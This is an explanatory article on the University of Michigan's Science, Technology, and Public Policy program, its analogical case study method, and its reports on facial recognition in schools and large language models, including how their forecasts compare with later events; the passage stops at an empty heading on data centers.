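# The University of Michigan's Science, Technology, and Public Policy program and its assessments of facial recognition and large language models

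## The program and its method of learning from older technologies

The Science, Technology, and Public Policy program (STPP) is a center for research, teaching and policy work at the University of Michigan's Gerald R. Ford School of Public Policy. STPP's *Science & technology for the public good* describes the program's mission as advancing the public interest, particularly social equity and justice, in the development and governance of science and technology. A research group within STPP, the Technology Assessment Project (TAP), writes reports on the likely social effects of new technologies. According to STPP's *Technology Assessment Project*, the group has produced four reports, on facial recognition (software that identifies people by comparing images of their faces with stored ones) in schools, COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy, large language models (LLMs, AI models trained on very large amounts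 of text to process and generate language) and advanced nuclear reactors. For each report, the researchers studied the histories of similar older technologies and inferred what was likely to follow from the new one. They call this the analogical case study (ACS) method.

The program goes back to 2005, when James Duderstadt, the university's president from 1988 to 1996, convened a task force on science and technology policy. He wanted to make the university more visible in the area and to train scientists and engineers to work more effectively in policy. The task force recommended hiring a senior and a junior professor to start a program, but the university hired only the junior one, Shobita Parthasarathy. She built STPP with the help of postdoctoral fellows and money Duderstadt obtained from the Dow Foundation. She directed it from 2006 to 2011 and took over again in 2016, according to the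 Ford School's *A program like no other* (2022).

Parthasarathy studied biology before taking a doctorate at Cornell in science and technology studies (STS), which examines the history, sociology and politics of science and technology. She was still STPP's director in August 2026, when Ramesh (2026) reported in *Shobita Parthasarathy named president-elect of global social studies of science body* that she had been elected to lead the Society for Social Studies of Science, an international STS association. Her three-year term was due to start that October, with the first year as president-elect. Molly Kleinman, the managing director, runs the program day to day.

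TAP is funded by grants. In 2021 the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation gave $165,000 for the research on LLMs, and STPP also received $400,000 from the Ford Foundation. Sloan and two university funds helped pay for the reactor report. One of those funds, the Michigan Memorial Phoenix Project, exists to promote peaceful uses of nuclear science. Lewis, Sibley and colleagues (2025) state in *The Reactor Around the Corner* that the conclusions are theirs alone. They expect the new reactors to cause significant social harm unless governments regulate them well, a conclusion that a funder of nuclear science would be unlikely to want.

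### Technology assessment and the idea of recurring patterns

Technology assessment is the systematic study of a technology's likely effects on society, done to inform policy. The US Congress had its own agency for this, the Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 until 1995, when Congress stopped funding it. Congress's auditors later took up some of the work, and university groups such as TAP also do some of it.

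Assessors have often asked narrow questions. *What's in the Chatterbox?* (Okerlund, Klasky et al., 2022) describes an early example. In 1964 several US agencies set up a committee to judge whether machine translation from Russian was worth funding. The committee found that human translations were more intelligible and accurate, and cheaper once the cost of editing the machine's output was included. Federal funding for the research then largely ended. Lewis and colleagues see the same narrowness in most assessments of new nuclear reactors, which concentrate on technical performance, safety, cost and weapons proliferation. TAP's researchers instead ask who gains, who loses and how institutions will change.

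*Cameras in the Classroom* (2020), by Galligan, Rosenfeld and colleagues, argues that innovations are "more predictable than we think", although policymakers often object that innovation moves too fast for its consequences to be known in advance. The paper supports this claim with two lessons from STS. The first is that technologies reflect the societies that make them. In the competitive private health care market of the United States, for example, companies tend to favor technically novel products, sometimes over ones that would be more useful for diagnosis or treatment. The second is that past controversies show who is likely to object to a new technology, on what grounds, and which remedies might work. Western publics have long wanted to limit government surveillance, so a new database of biological samples predictably raises fears about police access.

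The method assumes that societies respond to new technologies in recurring patterns. TAP's researchers have grown more confident of this over time. In 2022, Okerlund and colleagues wrote that they "hypothesize" that past responses allow them to anticipate future ones. Three years later, Lewis and colleagues wrote that "we know" societal responses show recurring patterns, but added that the patterns stay relatively stable "within a national context". That qualification limits the method, since the reports freely apply cases from one country to another. Galligan and colleagues, for instance, used British school cameras and India's national identity system to anticipate events in schools elsewhere.

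Some researchers try to anticipate a technology's effects by convening panels of citizens to study it and make recommendations. Others place social scientists in laboratories to prompt engineers to reflect on their choices, or bring experts and affected groups together to imagine scenarios. These approaches rely on what participants can foresee, whereas an ACS team starts from events that have already happened.

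### How an analogical case study proceeds

Okerlund and colleagues and Lewis and colleagues describe the procedure most fully. Combined, their accounts give these steps:

1. Assemble and train a team. Work on the LLM report began in May 2021, when faculty, staff, a postdoctoral fellow and students learned some basic ideas from the history and sociology of technology.

2. Read widely. The LLM team read speculative fiction by N. K. Jemisin, and the reactor team read Ted Chiang and Kim Stanley Robinson, to encourage unconventional thinking. Both teams also went through the existing literature on their subject. For LLMs this was small, and computer scientists and journalists had written nearly all of it.

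3. List older technologies of two types. Type 1 cases have a similar function to the new technology. For LLMs, that meant systems that process large amounts of data, often to predict something. Type 2 cases have had effects similar to those that observers already project for the new technology, such as racial bias or heavy energy use.

4. Research each case and present it to the group. The reactor team worked mainly from published histories and social science, and sometimes added news archives and informal interviews with experts.

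5. Look for patterns, then use them to find more cases. The reactor team's early work on lithium mining, high-yield wheat and vaccines suggested that technologies often shape relations between states. This led the team to Nord Stream 2, the gas pipeline from Russia to Germany.

6. Stop when further cases turn up no new implications. The LLM team went on until its members were "confident that we had exhausted" the implications they could anticipate.

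7. Group the patterns into a few broad implications and write recommendations. The LLM team condensed dozens of cases into six implications.

The teams treat a technology as a sociotechnical system, which includes the people, institutions and rules that make it work. Galligan and colleagues could therefore count police officers stationed in schools as a surveillance technology and compare them with cameras.

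Students do most of the case research and writing, and their supervisors encourage them to form opinions and make new arguments. This probably helps a team get beyond what specialists in one industry already worry about. The results also depend heavily on what earlier scholars chose to write about, and historians and sociologists of technology have written a great deal about controversies and disasters. Deciding when to stop is also a matter of judgment, since a team may run out of new ideas while there are still others to find.

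### One analogy in full: the spirometer

A spirometer measures how much air a person breathes in and out. Doctors use it to diagnose asthma, emphysema and other lung conditions. The patient breathes into a tube, and software compares the reading with a "normal" value. That value has long differed by race because of the false belief that Black people naturally have lower lung function than white people.

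Okerlund and colleagues trace the belief to slavery. White slaveholders used early versions of the test to argue that Black people were physically inferior, and ignored the effects of forced labor and abuse on the lungs of the people they tested. The lower figure for Black people went into printed reference tables and later into the machine's software. Most health workers who use the device do not know it is there. A Black patient therefore has to be sicker than a white one before the machine shows a problem. In 1999, when workers at an insulation manufacturer claimed disability payments for lung disease caused by asbestos, the company used the same belief to try to hold its Black employees to a stricter standard.

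Okerlund and colleagues argue that LLMs, like the spirometer, contain old, biased assumptions even though users take these tools to be objective. They ask the reader to imagine an LLM app that summarizes medical publications and recommends care. If the publications rest on racist assumptions or ignore the needs of some groups, the advice is likely to be wrong for those groups, and neither doctor nor patient will easily see why. They expect the same problem in criminal justice, housing and education. A patient also needs coordination and some strength to use a spirometer properly, and people usually blame the patient when a reading goes wrong. Okerlund and colleagues expect users to take the blame for an LLM's errors in the same way.

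The inference about inherited bias is plausible, but the two technologies differ in ways that Okerlund and colleagues do not discuss alongside it. The spirometer's bias is a single explicit adjustment that always pushes in the same direction, and anyone who knows about it can find and remove it. Okerlund and colleagues wrote in April 2022 that diagnosis had not changed despite years of criticism, but in 2023 the American Thoracic Society, the main US professional body for lung medicine, recommended reference values that do not depend on race. An LLM has no single adjustment to remove, because what it has learned about race and medicine is spread across billions of numerical parameters, and its answer can change with the wording of the question. Its corpus, the texts on which developers train it, may also include papers that criticize the racial adjustment, so it could reproduce the error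 in one answer and the correction in the next. The analogy is a good reason to test medical LLMs for inherited assumptions, but it does not indicate how often such tests would find them.

### Objections to the method and the team's replies

The findings of an ACS depend largely on which cases are chosen, and the use of Type 2 cases can be criticized as circular. If critics fear that a new technology will be racially biased, and a team therefore collects older technologies that turned out to be racially biased, the collection will show racial bias. The cases may also usefully show how the bias took hold and whom it harmed, but they cannot show how common such an outcome is, because nobody has counted the comparable technologies that turned out fine.

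Harmful histories seem to be over-represented. Galligan and colleagues list eleven cases, from metal detectors to a court ruling on who owns a patient's cells, and attach a harm, a failure or a criticism to each. The list includes no school technology that did its job without much trouble, or that administrators tried and dropped. The later reports are less one-sided. For example, Okerlund and colleagues expected LLM apps to give some disabled and elderly people more privacy, because these people would depend less on human assistants.

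Researchers can also draw different lessons from the same history. Both the LLM report and the reactor report discuss the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Okerlund and colleagues concluded that companies blame users for a technology's faults until the problems grow too big to ignore. Lewis and colleagues concluded that when an industry regulates itself, its focus on profit draws attention away from new risks. Both readings fit the facts, and the method has no rule for choosing between them.

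Scholars who write about analogies have warned of problems like these. David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz, whom Lewis and colleagues credit with first proposing analogical case studies for this purpose, made the fairly modest claim in 2002 that knowing who responded to past innovations, and how, could help researchers understand patterns of response that "may emerge" around new ones. In *The Power of Analogies for Imagining and Governing Emerging Technologies* (2018), Claudia Schwarz-Plaschg examined comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms in early debates over nanotechnology. She argued that analogies stimulate the imagination but also restrict it, because each one frames the new technology in a particular way, and that people use them to persuade. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), a book on how officials use history, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May advised writing down the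 differences between two cases next to the likenesses, a step that would have strengthened the spirometer analogy.

TAP's forecasts are also hard to check because they come without probabilities and mostly without dates. TAP uses "could", "are likely to" and "will" with no stated scale. If a forecaster gives many events an 80% chance, readers can check whether about four in five of them happen, but they can't do this for events described only as "likely". Without a deadline, a forecast that has not come true can always be treated as still open.

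Some of the forecasts are nonetheless specific enough to be proved wrong. Okerlund and colleagues wrote that data centers would gain the legal status of "critical infrastructure" and that the authorities would treat attempted protests as criminal offenses. If data centers spread for years and neither happened, that forecast would be wrong. The expectation that LLMs will increase "social fragmentation" is much harder to test, because it names no measure or starting point and other causes could produce the same result. Many forecasts are also conditional. Lewis and colleagues expect harm from reactors "without robust governance frameworks", so if no harm came, they could credit good governance. A fair test would also exclude what was common knowledge at the time. Critics had documented bias and energy use in LLMs before TAP's team started work, and the team used those concerns to choose its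 cases, so it earns little credit for predicting them.

Lewis and colleagues offer a partial reply to the worry about case selection. They deliberately did not start with Chernobyl, Fukushima and Three Mile Island, the obvious Type 2 cases for a new reactor, because other scholars had covered them thoroughly and the team wanted to know what the wider history of technology could add. A broad selection also helped them spot moments when a different decision might have changed the outcome, which suggested policies. This guards against simply predicting a repeat of the last disaster, but it does not add more successes. Their stated aim is to help policymakers, companies and others make informed decisions, and a list of things to watch for may not need probabilities to do that. The objection is stronger where they state flatly what will happen.

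In the abstract of a July 2024 conference talk, *Using historical cases to shape public and policy discussion about emerging technologies*, Parthasarathy (2024) wrote that TAP had been able "to accurately predict many of the impacts" of the technologies it studied. She also wrote that the team had succeeded in shaping the debate on LLMs, including the agendas of researchers, advocates and policymakers. She acknowledged that the "meta-analysis" and the lack of quantitative data had puzzled some readers, but said that most appreciated the analysis and recommendations. The abstract contains no count of correct and incorrect predictions and no evidence of influence, so both claims need checking against events.

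### Vaccine hesitancy and nuclear reactors

Wang, Rodriguez Morales and colleagues (2021) applied the method outside AI in *In Communities We Trust*, which examines people's reluctance to take COVID-19 vaccines. Because this reluctance already existed, they were explaining it at least as much as forecasting it. They attributed it to mistrust of institutions, which they traced to two causes. One was failure within scientific and technical institutions, as in the US approval of the painkiller Vioxx and the contamination of drinking water in Flint, Michigan. The other was the long mistreatment of marginalized groups, including forced sterilization under laws that thirty-three US states passed in the early twentieth century. They argued that false information spread easily because people had already stopped trusting official sources, and recommended that governments fund local engagement rather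 than national education campaigns. They also included "model cases" of how institutions might rebuild trust, which partly answers the complaint that the method collects only failures.

The 2025 reactor report is about small modular reactors, which produce up to about a third as much electricity as a conventional large reactor and which developers plan to assemble from factory-made parts. STPP and the university's nuclear engineers studied about 40 cases for the report, including whale oil, dynamite, railroad track gauges and cookstoves. From Nord Stream 2 and similar cases, they concluded that countries exporting reactors will use them to gain leverage over the countries that buy them. They also expect developers to put markets ahead of the public good and to overlook local and Indigenous knowledge. They expect environmental harm to fall mostly on marginalized communities, and many of the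 promised local jobs to go to people from elsewhere who have the right training.

The report's first chapter follows the LLM team's basic procedure and uses the same two types of case. The main change is that Type 1 is looser. Lewis and colleagues count electric vehicles as similar in function to a reactor, which is easy to accept, but they also count high-yield wheat and COVID-19 vaccines because people developed all of them in response to a perceived crisis. These technologies are alike more in why people developed them than in what they do. The looser definition admits more cases but makes each one weaker evidence. It will be some time before anyone can judge how accurate these forecasts are, because most of the small reactor projects the team surveyed around the world are still plans or designs.

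## Facial recognition in schools: the 2020 report and what followed

Galligan and colleagues published TAP's first report in August 2020, when a few American school districts had begun to install facial recognition. They urged governments to ban the technology from schools. New York State did so in 2023, but use of the technology has spread elsewhere.

### How facial recognition works and why schools bought it

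A facial recognition system first finds a face in a camera image. It then measures features such as the distance between the eyes and turns them into a set of numbers, called a faceprint, to compare with stored faceprints. In one-to-one matching, the system checks whether a person is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. School security systems mostly use one-to-many matching, which searches a database for anyone who resembles the person on camera.

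Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the operator chooses how high a score must be to count as a match. Raising this threshold reduces false positives (reported matches between two different people) but increases false negatives (missed matches). The harm from each type of error depends on how a school uses the system. If the software looks for people on a list of barred visitors, a false positive sends a guard after an innocent person. If it flags everyone who is not in a database of students and staff, a false negative does the same, because the system fails to recognize a student and reports an intruder.

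School security was a $2 billion industry in the United States, and school shootings had led administrators to look for something more accurate and less obtrusive than guards and metal detectors. In 2015–16, 81% of public schools had security cameras, so many could add facial recognition just by installing software. The software could also monitor every camera feed at once, which staff could not, and it could take attendance or charge students for lunch.

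### The five expected effects

Galligan and colleagues expected facial recognition to make racism in schools worse, because of both its errors and the people using it. In the late 1990s, Black and Latino residents made up 49.3% of New York City's population but 83.6% of the people police stopped under "stop and frisk", a policy of stopping and searching anyone who seemed suspicious. Police officers work in 51% of US high schools with mostly Black or Latino students, compared with 42% of all high schools. Metal detectors are also more common in these schools, and they make students feel less safe even after researchers control for the level of violence. These cases are good evidence of where schools would put the cameras and how staff would treat the students the cameras flag. They are weaker evidence about the scanning itself, because a camera at a door scans everyone, while an officer chooses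 whom to stop.

The second expected effect was that students would come to see constant surveillance as normal. More than a million secondary students in the UK have given their schools their fingerprints, which they use to pay for lunch or borrow books. In India, 1.2 billion people had enrolled in Aadhaar, the national identity system, and needed it for welfare, mobile phones and many other services. Aadhaar data also leaked, and reporters paid the equivalent of eight dollars for access to people's names and contact details. If India's government could not protect such data, a local school district would probably struggle too, and a child cannot replace stolen facial data like a password.

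Surveillance might also narrow a school's idea of an "acceptable" student. British students reported that staff watching the cameras were quicker to suspect young people in hoodies. Aadhaar, India's biometric ID system, excluded manual laborers and leprosy patients because it could not read their damaged fingerprints or eyes. In the state of Jharkhand, one household in five could not collect its food rations, more than five times the rate before Aadhaar. Galligan and colleagues feared that students the software could not recognize would similarly have trouble buying lunch or registering for class.

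They also expected companies to turn students' data into a product. Vigilant Solutions, a surveillance company, gave away license-plate cameras to enlarge a database that it sold to police. The law offered people little protection against this kind of trade. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor had used a leukemia patient's cells to develop and patent a valuable cell line without telling him. California's Supreme Court ruled that the doctor should have told the patient, but that the patient did not own the cells. Biobanks, which store biological samples and health data for research, also usually ask for consent without granting ownership. The analogy to student data is imperfect because the judges considered the value of medical research, a defense that Galligan and colleagues concede a facial recognition company could not use.

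The last effect, "institutionalizing inaccuracy", concerns errors that persist because of the people and organizations using a technology. In one 12-month period, judges in two states threw out more than 30,000 breathalyzer tests because police had not maintained or calibrated the devices properly. Fingerprint examiners sometimes reach different conclusions about the same print at different times. Schools with little money or technical staff could easily let their software and photographs go out of date, a problem that better algorithms would not solve.

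### What happened with cameras in British schools

British schools installed cameras to deter crime and identify suspects, and staff then used them to catch students smoking, bullying or skipping class. This is mission creep, the use of a technology beyond its stated purpose. Much of the argument for a ban depends on this risk, since a school that buys facial recognition to keep out intruders could also use it to track its students.

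Most of the evidence comes from Emmeline Taylor, a criminologist who interviewed students and staff at a small number of English schools. Students told her they resented the cameras and felt distrusted. Interviews like these can show that mission creep happened and how it felt, but not how common it was. Galligan and colleagues nevertheless write in their executive summary that the cameras became "most often used for monitoring student behavior", though the full report contains no count of uses to support this. The report also draws on interviews by Michael Birnhack and colleagues with children in Israeli primary schools, not British secondary schools.

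Other figures do show that the cameras spread widely. In 2012 the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained data from more than 2,000 British secondary schools and found that 207 had cameras in toilets or changing rooms.

The claim that cameras rarely deter crime has weaker support. Galligan and colleagues base it mainly on a 2005 British government study of 14 camera systems in places such as town centers, housing estates and car parks. None were in schools. In 2019 Eric Piza and colleagues reviewed 40 years of evaluations and found that cameras reduced crime by about 13% on average, with the largest effects in car parks. Schools may differ, but a school official could reasonably read the review as modest support for cameras.

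### The argument for a ban

Galligan and colleagues weigh an uncertain benefit against several likely harms. School shootings are so rare that no district could tell whether facial recognition had prevented one. The harms would fall on children who have to attend school and cannot meaningfully refuse. Galligan and colleagues doubt that regulation would be enough, because officials often lack the expertise to judge the products and schools tend to keep a system once they have paid for it.

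They add that perfect accuracy could make the technology "even more damaging". A flawless system could track each student from the gate to the lunch counter, help staff punish more minor offenses and produce more valuable data. They are right about surveillance, but perfect accuracy would also end mistaken identifications and racial differences in error rates, two of the report's main complaints. A system that stored only the faces of a few barred adults and immediately discarded every other scan would cause few of the remaining harms. The case for a complete ban therefore depends on whether schools would keep to such a narrow use.

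Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association, a trade group, said schools wanted to screen visitors, not monitor students, according to Foss's *Amid moratorium, state issues report on use of biometrics in school settings* (2023). School officials have tended to argue for local control. The New York State School Boards Association objected to the state's 2020 moratorium, according to the Security Industry Association's *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12 Schools* (2023). When the state later banned facial recognition outright, the head of a Long Island school boards' group told Newsday that he agreed with the decision but thought districts should make their own choices about security.

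In case governments rejected a ban, Galligan and colleagues made 15 further recommendations:

- National governments should impose a moratorium on facial recognition in schools, which the team expected to last five years. Meanwhile they should pass privacy laws, appoint an advisory committee to design regulations, and set limits on error rates.
- States should appoint their own committees if there are no national rules, and open technology offices to help schools.
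- Schools should use an alternative if one exists. Otherwise they should evaluate the technology before buying it, write a plan for its use, avoid products that draw on students' social media, and not use it to police behavior. They should delete student data every year, employ someone in each school to manage the system, keep families informed, and run a pilot with criteria for success chosen in advance.

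Several of these measures would be expensive. A full-time specialist in every school might cost more than the software over a few years, so a district that followed the list would often decide not to buy the software. Congress did not adopt the moratorium, which would have ended in about 2025.

### False alarms and accuracy

Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when real intruders are rare. Suppose a school has a watchlist of 100 barred people and its software wrongly matches one in every 100,000 pairs of faces. The system compares each person who enters with all 100 faces, so each scan has about a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm. If 1,000 people enter on each of 180 school days, the school gets about 180 false alarms a year from 180,000 scans.

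Now suppose that people on the watchlist try to enter twice a year and the system detects 90% of these attempts. That gives an average of 1.8 real alarms a year, so the share of alarms that are real is:

1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 180) ≈ 1%

Staff would have to handle about 100 false alarms for every real one. If the false-positive rate were 100 times lower, half the alarms would be real. If false positives were ten times as common for a group making up one-fifth of the students as for everyone else, that group would account for about 71% of the false alarms.

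Police in South Wales had a similar problem when they used live facial recognition at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff. Of the system's 2,470 alerts, 2,297 were wrong. The police replied that officers checked each alert, and that they had made more than 450 arrests in early use of the system, none of them of people it had misidentified. Galligan and colleagues point out that the police control these statistics and that even a brief mistaken stop can be dangerous, particularly for people of color.

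Galligan and colleagues took their evidence of racial differences in accuracy from tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. In December 2019 NIST published results for 189 algorithms from 99 developers. In one-to-one matching, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Women, children and elderly people also had higher false positive rates. Galligan and colleagues do not mention that the algorithms varied widely, or that some of the more accurate one-to-many algorithms showed no measurable racial difference in false positives. The error rate they give for white men, at most 0.8%, comes from a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of software that guesses a person's gender rather than their identity.

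The full report states that complete accuracy is almost impossible. A one-page summary published by the University of Michigan goes further, claiming that "it is impossible to achieve high levels of accuracy with this technology". That claim was already wrong in 2020. NIST had found in 2018 that the best algorithms failed in 0.2% of searches of a database of 26.6 million photographs, down from 4% in 2014. By 2025, the leading algorithms missed about 0.1% of people in NIST's tests on good-quality photographs.

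Recognizing faces on live cameras is harder, because people move and look away. But with a watchlist of 10,000 faces, a police system tested by Britain's National Physical Laboratory in 2023 recognized 89% of the people on the list who walked past and wrongly flagged about one passerby in 6,000. With a list of only 100, the school in the example above could expect less than one false alarm a year from software that good. A school with poor cameras and old software would do worse, as would one that put students on its watchlist, because algorithms mix up children more often than adults. Children's faces also change quickly, so schools would need new photographs at least once a year.

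Parker told Foss in 2023 that demographic bias was "mostly a solved problem" and that the newest products showed no such differences. But the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in 2024 that, although overall error rates had become very low, false positives were still more common for Black, Asian and Native American people. The remaining gap matters less when errors are rare, though a district still has to check which algorithm it is buying.

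### Lockport and New York State

The best-known American case is Lockport, a small city near Niagara Falls. Its school district spent $1.4 million on facial recognition as part of a $3.8 million security project. State auditors later found that the bidding broke state law and the district's own rules, according to Biometric Update's *NY State audit finds bidding for school facial recognition system was improper*. The system used 300 cameras to look for people barred from school property. State officials let the district switch it on in January 2020, after the district agreed not to put students on the watchlist.

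The pandemic closed New York's schools that March, so the system ran for less than three months of normal schooling. That was too short to show whether it made anyone safer or whether staff would have found other uses for it. VICE News reported that the supplier had misled district officials about racial differences in the system's error rates, which the supplier disputed (Lieberman, 2020, *New York Banned Facial Recognition in Schools. Will Other States Follow?*).

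The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) had been campaigning against facial recognition in schools since 2018, and in 2020 it sued the state over Lockport. By May 2020 state officials had stopped approving grants for the technology, according to Biometric Update's *New York state halts funding for biometric facial recognition system in schools*. Both houses of the legislature had passed a moratorium by July 22, and Governor Andrew Cuomo signed it on December 22. It covered all biometric technology, which identifies people by physical traits such as faces or fingerprints, but made exceptions for some school employees. The NYCLU later reported that state officials had approved grants for facial recognition while the moratorium was in force.

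The law also ordered a study by the state's information technology office, which published its report in August 2023. The office concluded that the risks of facial recognition in schools might outweigh the benefits. According to Time, one of the office's main arguments was that 70% of school shooters between 1980 and 2019 had been current students. A watchlist of outsiders would not stop most of them. This is a more direct objection to the security case than the one Galligan and colleagues emphasized, that rare events are difficult to measure.

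In September 2023 the state's education commissioner, Betty Rosa, banned schools from buying or using facial recognition until further notice. She cited the risk of more false positives for people of color, women, children and other groups, the technology's possible use without parental consent, and the lack of real cases in which it had helped prevent violence (New York State Education Department, 2023). Because a commissioner can withdraw such an order, a member of the state assembly introduced a bill in January 2024 to ban biometric technology in schools by law (New York State Senate, 2024).

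There is little sign that the Michigan report caused any of this. The legislature had already passed the moratorium when the report came out, and Cuomo's signature four months later completed a process that the NYCLU and local parents had started. Rosa's order does not cite the report. It refers to studies that the technology office had reviewed but does not name them, so an indirect influence is possible. The law required that office to consult the police, education officials and New York's public universities, according to the text published by the New York State Senate.

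The order's reasons overlap with TAP's, but the NYCLU had been making the same arguments for years. Galligan and colleagues treated fingerprinting in schools as a warning about where facial recognition would lead, whereas the New York State Education Department described the risks of fingerprinting as minimal and let local schools decide whether to use it.

### Other states and countries

In 2014, Florida banned schools from collecting students' biometric data, although Galligan and colleagues wrote that no policy anywhere specifically regulated facial recognition in schools. Colorado passed a temporary ban on new school contracts in 2022. Its schools must now delete facial recognition data within 18 months, according to *Facial recognition technology and security in Kazakh schools* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells the technology. TAP recommended a limit of one school year. In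 Texas, one district has installed facial recognition at 32 entrances, according to *Mapping Facial Recognition in Schools* (November 2026), by the campaign group Privacy International.

European authorities had already ruled against some uses of facial recognition in schools before TAP's report. In 2019 Sweden's data protection authority fined a municipality for using it to take attendance at a high school. In early 2020 a French court ruled against plans to use it to control entry to two high schools. Both decisions applied the European Union's general privacy law, finding that students could not freely consent and that schools had less intrusive alternatives. Since February 2025, EU law has also banned software that infers students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

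British schools later used facial recognition mainly in cafeterias. In 2021 nine schools in North Ayrshire, Scotland, introduced it for lunch payments, and the council suspended it after the data protection regulator made inquiries. In 2024 the regulator reprimanded a school in Essex that had started using facial recognition for lunches without first assessing the risks. The school had assumed that parents consented unless they returned a form objecting. It had used fingerprints for the same purpose before, which fits TAP's expectation that one kind of biometric system would make the next seem normal.

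Schools' use of facial recognition has grown most where the law is weaker. Privacy International cites reports of the technology in nearly 1,000 schools in China and more than 60 educational institutions in Russia. In Serbia, investigators had to search purchasing records to learn that schools had cameras capable of facial recognition. After receiving a submission from Privacy International, the United Nations special rapporteur on the right to education recommended in November 2024 that states ban the technology from educational institutions.

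These reports support the forecast that surveillance would spread into ordinary school routines. They offer less support for the one about selling students' data, since they mostly describe uses for attendance, meals and entry. The closest match to TAP's analogies is in the Indian state of Karnataka, which plans to use facial recognition for attendance in more than 52,000 schools and to link it to the database for free midday meals. If the software fails to recognize a child, that child could miss lunch, much as families in Jharkhand missed their rations. The system is still only planned, so its failure rate is unknown, and teachers may be able to override it.

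## Large language models: the 2022 report and what followed

TAP published its report on LLMs in April 2022, after almost a year of work. When Okerlund and colleagues were writing it, few people outside the field had heard of LLMs. The best-known model was OpenAI's GPT-3, which app developers paid to use. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, according to the University of Michigan's *A year of ChatGPT* (2023).

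### How the report describes language models

Okerlund and colleagues describe three steps in making an LLM. Developers first assemble a corpus, mostly from web pages and digitized books. GPT-3's corpus was 570 gigabytes, or roughly 570,000 long books. They then train the model on the corpus, adjusting its parameters until it is good at predicting which words come next. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and one outside estimate put the cost of training it at $4.6 million. Finally, developers fine-tune the model on a small set of chosen examples. OpenAI used 80 examples to change how GPT-3 answered questions on subjects such as violence and injustice.

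Two test results worried the team. People who had to guess whether GPT-3 or a human had written a news article were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. GPT-3 also tended to link Islam with violence and Black people with negative words.

Much of the criticism came from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They argued that LLMs use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudice from training data too large for anyone to check, and produce fluent text without understanding it. Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, said the company fired her for refusing to make major revisions to the paper. Google said she had resigned.

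Okerlund and colleagues agreed with the paper but thought it understated the environmental harm, because data centers would also hurt the people living near them. They added questions about how companies would win acceptance for LLMs, who would take the blame for errors, and what would happen to skilled professions.

### The six expected effects

The team expected companies to cause environmental injustice by building data centers on cheap land, which would displace or pollute poor communities. American highway building had similarly displaced about 32,400 families a year in the early 1960s, many of them from Black and immigrant neighborhoods that planners called blighted. The team looked to pipeline protests for signs of how governments would treat opponents of the data centers. More than a dozen states have laws against interfering with "critical infrastructure", and in 2018 officers working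 for a pipeline company in Louisiana used one to arrest three protesters in a canoe and a kayak. The authorities later dropped the charges.

Okerlund and colleagues argued that growing demand for data would undermine individual consent, as it had with DNA databases. Police identified the Golden State Killer, a serial murderer in California, through the genetic profiles of distant relatives, so one person's decision to share DNA affected a whole family. An LLM might similarly combine scattered posts into a profile of someone who had shared very little. The researchers expected people to respond by sharing less online, and developers to seek out text from marginalized groups, perhaps unethically, to make their models less biased.

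The team used the history of early cars to predict how LLMs would become normal. Farmers called the car the "devil wagon" because it scared their livestock, until some of them found that they could use its engine to shell corn and shear sheep. Manufacturers then changed their designs and advertising to suit these uses. The team expected LLM companies to encourage people to find their own uses too, and to try to get the technology into trusted institutions quickly. It also expected the companies to blame users when the technology failed, as Boeing blamed pilots after the first 737 MAX crash.

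The report's examples of inequality are the spirometer and a tool that child-welfare officials use in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to estimate a child's risk of harm. The estimate is based partly on the family's use of public services. Wealthier families pay for childcare or therapy privately and leave no such record, so being poor raises a family's score. The team expected similar errors when agencies, insurers and banks used LLMs. They also expected models built mainly on English and Chinese text to push other languages aside.

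Okerlund and colleagues used genetic counselors as their model for how LLMs would change labor and expertise. Home genetic tests took over much of the counselors' routine work and left them with the more complex and stressful cases. Okerlund and colleagues thought LLMs would change most occupations in this way and abolish only a few, such as content moderation on social media. They expected unions to lead the resistance.

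The last effect the report predicted was social fragmentation. When schools adopted the plagiarism detector Turnitin, other companies began helping students evade it. LLMs would start the same arms race among writers of all kinds and create "cultures of suspicion on a massive scale". They would also give people information that suited their existing views. But the team saw a benefit here too, because patients and activists could use LLMs to understand technical material and argue with experts.

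### The case study of science

Publishers such as Elsevier own most recent scientific papers. Okerlund and colleagues expected these publishers to build their own LLMs and use them to keep universities subscribing. They also expected scientists to try to build free alternatives and struggle, as scientists had against Myriad Genetics. Myriad lost its US monopoly on testing for breast cancer genes in 2013, but patients and doctors still preferred it because it owned the best database for interpreting results.

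The team was partly right about publishers. In 2024 Elsevier launched Scopus AI, which summarizes research for subscribers, although it runs on OpenAI's technology. The team also thought publishers were less likely to sell their texts to technology companies, but in May 2024 Informa, which owns the publisher Taylor & Francis, announced that Microsoft would pay more than $10 million for access to its content.

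The forecast about translation was largely wrong. Okerlund and colleagues wrote that LLM translations would "likely be filled with errors" and that scientists would stop using LLMs for translation. In 2024 Tom Kocmi and colleagues reported in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that LLMs were among the best systems for most of the 11 language pairs in an annual translation contest. They did not consider translation solved, and the concern about errors remains reasonable for languages with little digital text.

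They also expected LLMs to produce conservative peer reviews, because a model that learns from old papers would undervalue new ideas. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), by Giuseppe Russo Latona and colleagues, estimated that reviewers at a large machine-learning conference had used AI for at least 15.8% of reviews. These reviews gave higher scores on average, which suggests leniency. But the study did not test whether AI treats unusual papers worse than conventional ones, so the forecast remains unresolved.

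A less prominent forecast has proved more accurate. The team expected a proliferation of papers reporting correlations, many of them spurious, from large datasets. Tulsi Suchak and colleagues (2025) searched for formulaic papers that used one US health survey to link a single factor to a disease. They found about four a year from 2014 to 2021 and 190 in the first ten months of 2024. They suspected that AI tools had contributed but could not show this for individual papers.

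### Data centers, water and power bills

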